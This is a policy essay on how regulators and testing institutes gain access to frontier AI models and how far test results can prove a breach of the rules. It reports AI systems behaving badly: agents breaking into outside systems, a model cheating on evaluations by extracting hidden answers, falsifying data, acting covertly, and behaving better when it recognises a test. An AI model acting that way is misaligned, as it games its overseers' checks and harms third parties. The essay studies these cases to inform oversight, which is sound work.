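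Secret questions also do not help anyone check a result the developer has already reported. Suppose Larkfield, whose limit for release is 100 of the 200 exercises, ran the full set five times, and the model solved 84, 88, 90, 97 and 104. Larkfield reports only the middle score, 90. This may be a fair summary, but it hides that the model crossed the limit in one of the five runs. An outsider would need the logs of all five runs to find this out, and the exercises themselves to judge whether they were hard enough.

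The Commission can ask for these records, but it must know to ask for the discarded runs and trust that Larkfield has handed over all of them. Outsiders with direct access to the logs would not need to rely on Larkfield's selection.

In 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the logs of more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A regulator could not have made that search from outside, and it would have had little reason to request those logs before the attack.

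### Versions that the public never uses

Developers often have a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has not been through the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Testers need this version to find out what a model can do. With it, they could rerun the 20 exercises that Larkfield's model refused and would not have to decide how to count the refusals.

Testing only the version without safeguards would also be a mistake, because the public will use the one with them. AISI switched off the safeguards when it tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated network. Both models broke in on every run that AISI completed. The results are evidence of what the models can do, but they do not show that an ordinary user could get the released product to do the same. Help Net Security lists other limits of the test, including that the network had no human defenders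 and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder for outsiders to judge. Voluntary testing agreements mostly cover the weeks before a release, but a model can do damage earlier, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

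The AI Act may not cover a model that is still in testing. According to Hardwareluxx, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions, and experts doubt that it applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Even on this broader reading, the Commission could not examine a model in testing until it escaped.

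California's SB 53 covers internal use before anything goes wrong, but it gives the state only the developer's summaries of its risk assessments.

### Testing institutes depend on permission

Institutes such as AISI and CAISI test models before release because developers let them. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. The institutes' access has sometimes gone well beyond sending requests to a model. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of their filters, details of how the safeguards worked and information about known weaknesses.

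This access can produce findings that matter to a regulator. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic released a later version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had given comparable American organisations access but had not let AISI test the model before release, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations",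 and reporter.gr's Greek news article *ΗΠΑ* reported that the company was also working with the US government to widen access over time.

AISI still had some access to models, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Later that month, however, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

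The UK announced on 12 October that AISI would keep its access. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Narayan said AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other models he did not name (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). It does not appear to be public whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

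American developers also take part in CAISI's tests voluntarily, and Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary testing framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer has to show in these tests, or whether a poor result would have any consequences.

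However, "voluntary" may be a poor description of access in the United States. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. News summaries on the page of ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describe a dispute over a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although it suggested the problem was only a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It later tightened its safeguards and offered the government expanded early access to end the dispute.

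This is one of the clearest cases of a government acting on how a frontier model behaves. The government used a trade power that did not depend on a legal standard for how safe a model must be. Developers that saw this happen have a strong reason to agree when officials next ask to test a model.

The EU had to negotiate for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received GPT-6 Astra about a week after OpenAI launched it, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April and offered ENISA access in late May, but the two sides then spent months arguing about the type and scope of that access, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The American export restrictions complicated the talks. By 10 September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but Anthropic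 had already released Mythos 5.1, which the agency did not get.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen asking that ENISA get access. A parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Clubic reports that the Commission would not say whether political pressure had led to the agreement. The Commission's new enforcement powers may also have helped, since ENISA received the model less than six weeks after the Commission gained them, but there is no public evidence that they did.

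### Access without power, power without access

The table shows how the ability to test models and the power to act on the results were divided in early December 2026.

| Body | Access to closed models | What it can do to a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI (UK) | Often before release, if the developer agrees | Publish findings and give advice |
| CAISI (US) | Before release, if the developer agrees | Publish findings and give advice |
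| ENISA (EU) | After launch, through negotiation | Give advice |
| AI Office (EU) | Can demand access under Article 92, but has no known evaluation | Seek fines, restrictions or a recall through the Commission |
| California's attorney general | No known access; relies on subpoenas and public evidence | Sue for penalties and court orders |

Critics of AISI's position often point to its lack of power. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that relies on developers to volunteer their models "has no teeth", according to The Next Web. He wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. AISI has said it "is not seeking to mandate requirements" for frontier developers and wants to help them establish best practice.

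AISI may get access partly because it can't punish developers. A developer can show it an unfinished model with little risk of a fine. If AISI could punish OpenAI for what it found, OpenAI's lawyers might allow only the access that the law required. AISI would then need a legal right to test models and staff to defend its findings in court. Voluntary testing may find more problems than compulsory testing would, as long as developers keep agreeing to it and fix what the testers find.

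One could try to combine the two by having an institute pass its findings to a regulator, but this would be difficult across borders. If AISI found before release that Larkfield's filter let through 300 of 1,000 malicious requests, Larkfield might object to AISI sharing that result with the EU's AI Office, and could withhold its next model from AISI. The AI Office could instead repeat the test, but it would first have to learn that there was a problem to look for.

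A lack of legal access doesn't explain why the AI Office has relied on documents since August. It has the right to demand deeper access than AISI is known to have had, including access to a model's weights. But that right doesn't provide the working test environments, contacts among the developer's engineers and experience with earlier models that AISI has built up over three years. The AI Office was still preparing its own test environments in September, so practical limits on access probably explain part of its caution.

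The EU's legal right also has a geographic limit. The AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that Anthropic offers only to American organisations. Such a model could still put Europeans at risk if somebody stole it or if it escaped from a test.

### Why developers limit access

The most serious objection is that a model's weights could be stolen. They cost an enormous amount to produce, and anyone who copied them could run the model without its safeguards. Even partial access can leak secrets, since researchers have worked out details of a model's internal design from log-probabilities alone. Hurel and colleagues list seven risks from outside testing: model theft, reconstruction of the model's abilities, manipulation of the model, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the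 test ends.

The usual answer is to let testers work on the model without giving them a copy. Testers can run many grey-box and some white-box methods through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or they can work at the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues also recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each tester needs, and logs of what testers did. Hurel and colleagues likewise recommend time limits and need-to-know access.

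These logs of every request help a developer catch a dishonest tester, but they also let the developer's staff see how the regulator is testing the model. A third party could perhaps hold the logs and open them only if somebody suspected a leak, although the developer and the regulator would both have to trust it.

Some technical methods are designed to reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer where evaluators can test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a claim, for example about how it trained a model, without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues think both could help but probably need to become more efficient before anyone can use them reliably on large models. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at the same time.

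Trade secrets are harder to protect with software because testers can remember what they learn. An evaluator that works for several developers might unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Confidentiality agreements and rules that separate an evaluator's teams can reduce this risk, but they can also stop the evaluator from publishing its findings. That restriction matters less to a regulator that has its own right to the information.

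Privacy is a problem mainly with logs and training data, which may contain personal information or customers' conversations. In a 2025 policy paper cited by Hurel and colleagues, the UK government named privacy, commercial secrecy and the lack of established ways to share information among the obstacles for outside assessors. A developer could remove names before sharing a log, or let testers search it without copying it. Tests of the model itself often need no personal data, so privacy is a weak reason to refuse them.

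Outside testing also takes staff time. Developers need people to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release, when those people are busiest. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and follow shared standards, so that they do not have to negotiate the terms from scratch each time. This would help with repeated tests, but the first thorough evaluation would probably remain expensive.

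Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, because companies often invite outside assessments when the law doesn't require them. This is not very convincing, since a company that gives testers a week of black-box access has shown only that it finds that much access worthwhile. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", which is more promising evidence, though still weaker than a completed evaluation.

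In 2026, developers had another reason to be careful. In August, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what the task required. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most testing around the end of September. ITPro also reported that configuration errors by Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

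A developer could reasonably ask whether outsiders can contain its most capable models. But OpenAI also lost control of its agents in its own tests, so the incidents are a reason for anyone who runs such tests to improve security, not evidence that developers run them more safely than others.

Hurel and colleagues propose a way to match security to the type of access. Their project held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. Their matrix rates the severity of each risk for each type of access, from querying the model to working with its internals and training data. For each risk, they suggest technical, procedural or contractual controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. They also want the industry to agree on common terms for levels of access, put shared security standards into practice, and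 update both as threats change.

A matrix like this could make it harder for a developer to refuse all access on general security grounds. If Larkfield objected to sharing log-probabilities, testers could ask which risk it had in mind and offer the matching control. But Hurel and colleagues do not try to define how much access is sufficient, so a developer could accept the whole framework and still offer very little. Their proposals also cover only companies and independent researchers, not tests by government regulators. A regulator would not need an invitation from the developer, and it might meet the same security standards more easily than a small research group.

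None of these methods overcomes an export restriction or a White House request to wait. When the American government limits who may use a model, neither the developer nor a foreign institute can decide to grant access, even if the developer is willing to share the model and the institute has excellent security. The UK resolved its dispute in October through diplomacy. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access to a model on its market, but it does not appear to have tested what would happen if American law forbade the developer to comply.

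## How far can a test result prove that a model breaks the rules?

Even if Larkfield gave the AI Office everything it asked for, including the model's weights, the test logs and several months to study them, the testers would see only a sample of what the model can do. The AI Office would have to argue from that sample to a legal conclusion, which is much easier when the tests have found something wrong than when they have found nothing.

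### How many trials are enough?

Testers send Larkfield's model 300 malicious requests, and the filter blocks them all. The filter's true failure rate could still be above zero. If it let through 1% of such requests, the chance of 300 blocks in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the testers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but they can't rule out 0.5%.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When n is large, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Testers would need about 3,000 failure-free trials to support a claim of "below 1 in 1,000", and about 30,000 for "below 1 in 10,000".

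Testers can send a filter 30,000 short requests with fairly little computing, but running a long agent task that many times takes far more. If each run took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median time on AISI's simulated company network, 30,000 runs would take about 146 years of computing time.

Agent tests usually involve few attempts. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack in three of ten attempts. Its success rate was 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would be very unlikely if the true rate were below 7%, as would three or fewer if it were above 65%. If the law set the limit at 5%, regulators could treat this result as a breach. If the limit were 50%, the result would prove neither a breach nor compliance.

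A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The interval for that result is about 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap so much that these 20 attempts alone can't show that the newer version was better at this attack.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release. Real tests rarely meet either condition. If Larkfield's 300 requests were 30 requests sent ten times each, the filter might block every copy of a request for the same reason. The test could then provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would support only "below 10%". An attacker would also look for requests that work rather than choose them at random.

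Small changes in a test can matter more than the number of trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 runs when they ruled it out more explicitly. The confidence interval for the higher rate is about 9% to 15%. More runs with the same instructions would have narrowed that interval, but they would not have shown that different wording could lower the rate to 0.4%.

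Taking a test's tasks from real use can make it more representative. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept the earlier conversation and had Astra produce the next turn, while another model simulated the responses of the software tools. An automated monitor flagged 34 turns (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 for the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The replays were fairly realistic. A model that compared them with the originals mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, and 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. But OpenAI's staff do not use Codex as the public does, and they were presumably not trying to misuse it, so the results are better evidence about careless behaviour than about what Astra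 would do for an attacker.

### The same runs, different scores

People can agree on what happened in a test and still disagree about the score. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

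| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its test suite has few tasks long enough to measure such a model. Only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

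If a law set the limit at 50 hours, the way METR counted cheating would decide whether the estimate was above or below it. The right way to count it depends on the danger the law addresses. If legislators worry that a model could carry out long research projects, a task it completed by finding the answer file should count as a failure. If they worry that a model will break into systems it has no permission to access, the cheating may be the most important result of the test.

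METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI that improves itself. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR wrote that the review did not change its conclusions. A regulator that relied on METR's conclusion in court would have to defend this evidence and the review arrangement, as well as the time horizon.

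The software around a model can also change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules as it plays. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second set-up, well above its best score with the first.

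ARC Prize reports both figures because the one from the standard software allows a fair comparison between companies, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A regulator comparing Larkfield with its competitors would want the first, but one asking what Larkfield's customers can do would want the second. The two are easy to confuse. News outlets widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the 7.8% came from the standard software, and TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same.

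Refusals raise a similar problem. Martino Lena pointed out that OpenAI counted them as successes, and the company's own figures show how much difference this made. The table gives Astra's results on four tests of whether a model can help a novice with laboratory work.

| Test | Original score | Score with refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology problems | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
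| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to making a biological threat | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The scoring method changed the outcome of only the hands-on knowledge test. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, uses a third method, which leaves out refusals. By that method, the model would score about 86% (63.33 ÷ 73.33) on this test, still above the threshold.

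OpenAI's method is sensible for a company that wants to avoid missing a danger. It would provide weaker evidence in an enforcement case, because nobody saw the model answer the questions it refused. Larkfield's lawyers could argue that a score of 90% was partly an assumption, unless the regulator had repeated the test on a helpful-only version of the model.

### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test. Testers try different prompts and settings, train the model further on similar tasks, get around its safeguards and connect it to tools. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists all of these methods. AISI acknowledged that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match the most a determined user could achieve.

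Developers also misread test results. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3, then found that two settings tripled them (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the official software had discarded the model's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Whichever side is right about the benchmark, a regulator that used the lower score to estimate the model's ability would have badly underestimated it.

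More computing power can raise a score too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from attempts in which the model could process up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) each. Its performance was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens.

The same test shows that a failure can prove little. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that the model was not necessarily bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts a month later, the first time any model had done so, according to The Decoder. Anthropic may have improved the model in the meantime, so this does not prove that AISI had underestimated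 the original. But a regulator that had approved a Mythos model because it failed Cooling Tower would have needed to reconsider within weeks.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers practise on the tasks they use for the final score. AISI avoids this by keeping separate sets of tasks for practice and testing.

### When a model knows that it is in a test

Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they may then behave better than they would in real use. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the evaluation organisation AVERI, describes an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on o3, a model from 2025. The researchers measured how often o3 acted covertly, for example by hiding something relevant from its user. When they removed the parts of o3's written reasoning where it considered that it might be in a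 test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect on behaviour, the experiment shows more than a correlation.

Running many trials doesn't solve this problem. Before OpenAI released Astra, Apollo Research gave it a simulated research task and checked whether it would falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It never did so in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause. By the 3/n rule, the rate under those instructions is therefore below 0.015%. But Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo Research's samples, depending on how much reasoning it used, and the testers had only three days. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates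 were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Reading a model's reasoning will not reveal every case in which it recognises a test either. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal workings for signs that it recognised tests without writing it down. It found such signs in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being in a test in only 0.8%.

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators therefore need much deeper access, including to a model's internal activity. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to recognising a test in Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and certain kinds of misbehaviour then increased somewhat. Apollo Research wants any developer that uses such a method to give outside evaluators an equivalent tool. It also argues that this access would help developers meet the Code of Practice, which requires tests to minimise the risk that a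 model deceives its testers.

Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule. The o3 experiment still supports its main point, since tests that did not alter the model's reasoning would have understated the rate of covert actions by almost half. Deeper access may not fix the problem, however. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity can be wrong, and Larkfield's lawyers could dispute what a pattern in that activity means more easily than they could dispute a transcript in which the model lies to a user.

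Better results may also become harder to interpret. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR wrote that if later models misbehaved much less, it could become more concerned that they had learned to avoid detection. It said evaluators could not settle this without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### The Volkswagen precedent

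Car makers have deliberately built products that met the rules only during tests. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to meet US emissions limits in the laboratory. On the road, the cars emitted more than 40 times the permitted level of pollution, and nobody exposed the deception for nearly seven years.

Manufacturers of heavy truck engines had done much the same in the 1990s. The official laboratory test averaged emissions across more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. The engines passed, but after a period on the road, their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make the trucks more responsive, which increased pollution. Coglianese and Nash put the excess at more than a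 million tons of nitrogen oxides.

Their longer study of the truck case, *The Law of the Test* (2017), concludes that performance standards leave a firm free to find a cheaper or better way to reach the goal, but that the same freedom lets it look for a cheaper way to pass the test. A regulator therefore has to keep looking for signs of evasion after a product has passed.

An AI developer could tailor its system to a known test without planning a fraud. If Larkfield knew which malicious requests the regulator would use, its engineers might keep adjusting the filter until it blocked every one. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* calls this kind of behaviour "teaching to the test". The filter would pass the test, but a slightly different request might get through.

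The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its engineers intended to deceive when they wrote software that changed how the engine ran. A model, however, may learn during training to behave differently in tests even if nobody at the company wants it to. That would make intent much harder to prove, although the AI Act also allows fines for negligence.

The Volkswagen scandal also shows that a performance standard can support a major case once somebody measures the product in realistic conditions. Coglianese and Nash cite a $14.7 billion judgment against the company. Its cars had passed tests for years, but measurements on the road could show that they were not clean.

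### What one bad result can prove

Most problems with testing weaken a clean result much more than a bad one. Weak prompts, a small budget or too few trials can hide a model's ability, but they can't make it break into a network that is beyond its ability. AISI's wording reflects this. It concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. AISI did not claim to know whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

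In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. With maximum reasoning and no production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. The test proves that GPT-5.6 Sol will sometimes attack systems outside its task under those conditions. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result does not prove it would respect every limit in real use, because the test covered only two planted services.

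To enforce a rule, a regulator normally has to prove a breach, whereas a body that certified models before release would have to conclude that they were safe. Before 2025, AISI thought the science was too immature for certification, and evaluators now have another reason for caution in evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. But these are poor reasons for a regulator to ignore a test result that suggests a model is dangerous.

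A few failures can cast doubt on a precise claim. If Larkfield's filter blocked 99% of malicious requests, the chance that three or more of the first 20 would get through would be about 1 in 1,000. The regulator would still have to show that its mix of requests was a fair test of Larkfield's claim.

Bad results can mislead too. AISI could not tell how far Astra's attacks on the simulated open-source projects depended on its suspicion that they were simulated. If Astra attacked only targets it correctly recognised as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking harmful actions in real incidents. A flaw in the test can also inflate a score. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out from a setting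 name containing "single_true" that each question had only one correct answer.

Even a valid test result may prove only part of a legal case. The table shows what a bad result could contribute under some of the main criteria.

| Legal criterion | What a bad result could prove | What the regulator would still have to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on materially false statements (California, New York) | That a specific claim about the model is untrue | That the claim was material, and that no good-faith exception applies |
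| Duty to follow the developer's own framework (California, New York) | That the model crossed a threshold in the framework | That the developer did not do what the framework then required |
| Duty to evaluate the model (AI Act) | That the developer's tests missed a dangerous ability | That state-of-the-art tests would have found it |
| "Serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk (AI Act) | Possibly the concern itself | That the danger is serious enough to count as a systemic risk |
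| Duty to mitigate systemic risk (AI Act) | That the model has a dangerous ability or a safeguard fails | How much risk remains, how much the law allows, and what the developer should have done |
| Pass marks for chatbots (China) | That the model failed the required test | Little more about the model |

False statements and broken thresholds are the easiest violations to prove with a bad test result. If the AI Office's testers got Larkfield's released model to solve 120 of the 200 hacking exercises, 20 more than Larkfield's framework allows, the company could not argue that better prompting would have lowered the score. It might argue that its framework covered only tests run by its own staff under its own rules. A developer that wanted to avoid this kind of case could write that condition into its framework.

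The AI Act's "serious and substantiated concern" may be the most useful standard for a regulator with one alarming test result, because its wording does not require a measured probability of harm. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not relied on it, so it is unclear how much evidence a court would expect.

Chance affects the result even under China's pass marks, where the test result itself is the criterion. A model that gives unacceptable answers 11% of the time should fail, but with a random sample of 1,000 questions it would pass about one time in six.

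Some test results have no legal effect. California's rules on incident reports exclude deception in a test designed to provoke it, so a tester could record such deception many times without triggering the duty to report it.

Larkfield would probably ask the regulator to reproduce any damaging result. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, another 100 runs would miss the behaviour about 90% of the time, and Larkfield might have updated the model by then. The regulator would need to keep the full log of the original run and a way to test the exact version that produced it.

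## Does structural compliance make models safer?

Tests can rarely prove that a model is safe, so regulators rely heavily on duties to plan, document and report. These duties protect the public only if they change what developers do or help someone notice problems. No study appears to have measured either effect for frontier models. The closest evidence comes from factories that had to plan how to pollute less, and from New York City employers that had to publish audits of their hiring software.

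### Factories that had to plan

Some American states have required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution without requiring them to reduce it. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, treats these programmes as a test of management-based regulation, in which each factory has to review its production processes and develop goals and procedures that will reduce risk.

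A later paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, covers the state programmes and the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. It uses differences in when states adopted their programmes and how they designed them. Suppose two similar paint factories face the same prices and federal rules, but only one is in a state with a planning law. If that factory's toxic releases fall faster, the planning law is a likely cause. The paper reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, and a significant effect of the federal Act on toxic releases.

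This supports structural duties, because the programmes did not legally require any factory to pollute less. But the evidence depends on what factories report. The same paper notes that closer monitoring could push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. For example, a factory that releases 120 tonnes might report only 100. If a new law makes it measure accurately and it also cuts its releases to 110, the reported figure rises even though the factory pollutes less.

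The same problem would be worse for AI. A regulator can count tonnes of a chemical, but the closest equivalent for a frontier model might be the number of incidents. If Larkfield reported two incidents last year and nine this year, its models might have become more dangerous, or its staff might have started searching the logs for incidents.

Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group. The few frontier companies mostly sell the same models in California, New York and Europe, so a new law tends to cover nearly every company at once. Comparing one company before and after the law would not help much either, because its models would have changed in the meantime.

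Factories may also have had a stronger reason than AI developers to act on their plans. A factory has often paid for the chemicals it releases, so a review can uncover savings. Some AI safeguards also pay for themselves, such as better protection against theft of a model's weights. But stricter filters annoy customers, and longer tests delay releases. The pollution evidence therefore makes it plausible that planning duties change what AI developers do, though I expect a weaker effect where safety costs money.

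### From a plan to a safer release

Coglianese and Nash (2006) explain in *Management-Based Strategies* that such rules aim directly at how a firm manages itself. One of their examples is Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the neighbours. The programme doesn't require any particular safety equipment, so it can prevent an accident only if the planning changes what happens in the plant.

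At Larkfield, an engineer might run hacking exercises that nobody would have run without the duty to assess cyber risk. If the model did badly, the engineer could cite the company's own framework to object to the release, which is easier than arguing from personal unease. A manager who had to sign the claim that the filter blocks 99% of malicious requests might ask how the staff had measured it, since a false statement could bring a penalty. An official who received assessments from ten developers could see that Larkfield's tests were the least thorough and examine Larkfield first.

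Each of these effects depends on someone using the document. If the engineer runs only easy exercises, the manager signs without asking questions, and the official files the assessment unread, Larkfield will have formally complied without making its model any safer.

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left open much of what they had to do about it. Employers created visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Over time, courts and agencies came to accept these structures as evidence of compliance, often without examining whether they worked. This is known as symbolic compliance. It doesn't require bad faith, since a personnel manager may sincerely believe in a procedure that achieves very little.

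Frontier AI law partly fits Edelman's account. The duties are vague, developers write their own frameworks, and the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign the Code of Practice. The account would fit fully if officials or judges began to treat a framework as proof that a developer had controlled its risks, which hasn't happened yet. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California instead uses the company's policies and assurances as evidence against it.

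### A hiring law with an exit

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a regulator depends on companies to identify themselves. In July 2023, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city became the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses such an algorithm must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and gender bias, publish the audit report, and post a notice with the job listing. The law doesn't set a pass mark for the audit, so it is a nearly pure test of structural compliance.

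For the study, 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then checked the results and asked employers to correct errors, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Only 267 of the employers had an open job in the city when a student visited their website. Among those, the researchers found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%).

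The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the law gives employers substantial discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Of 100 employers that post nothing, for example, 60 might use no hiring algorithm, 30 might use one but have decided that the law doesn't cover it because a recruiter makes the final choice, and 10 might be ignoring the law. The study calls the absence of a notice "null compliance" because it doesn't show whether the employer complied.

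In most of the published audits, the tools met the rule of thumb federal officials use to check for bias. But these audits may not be representative, because an employer with a bad audit has the strongest reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

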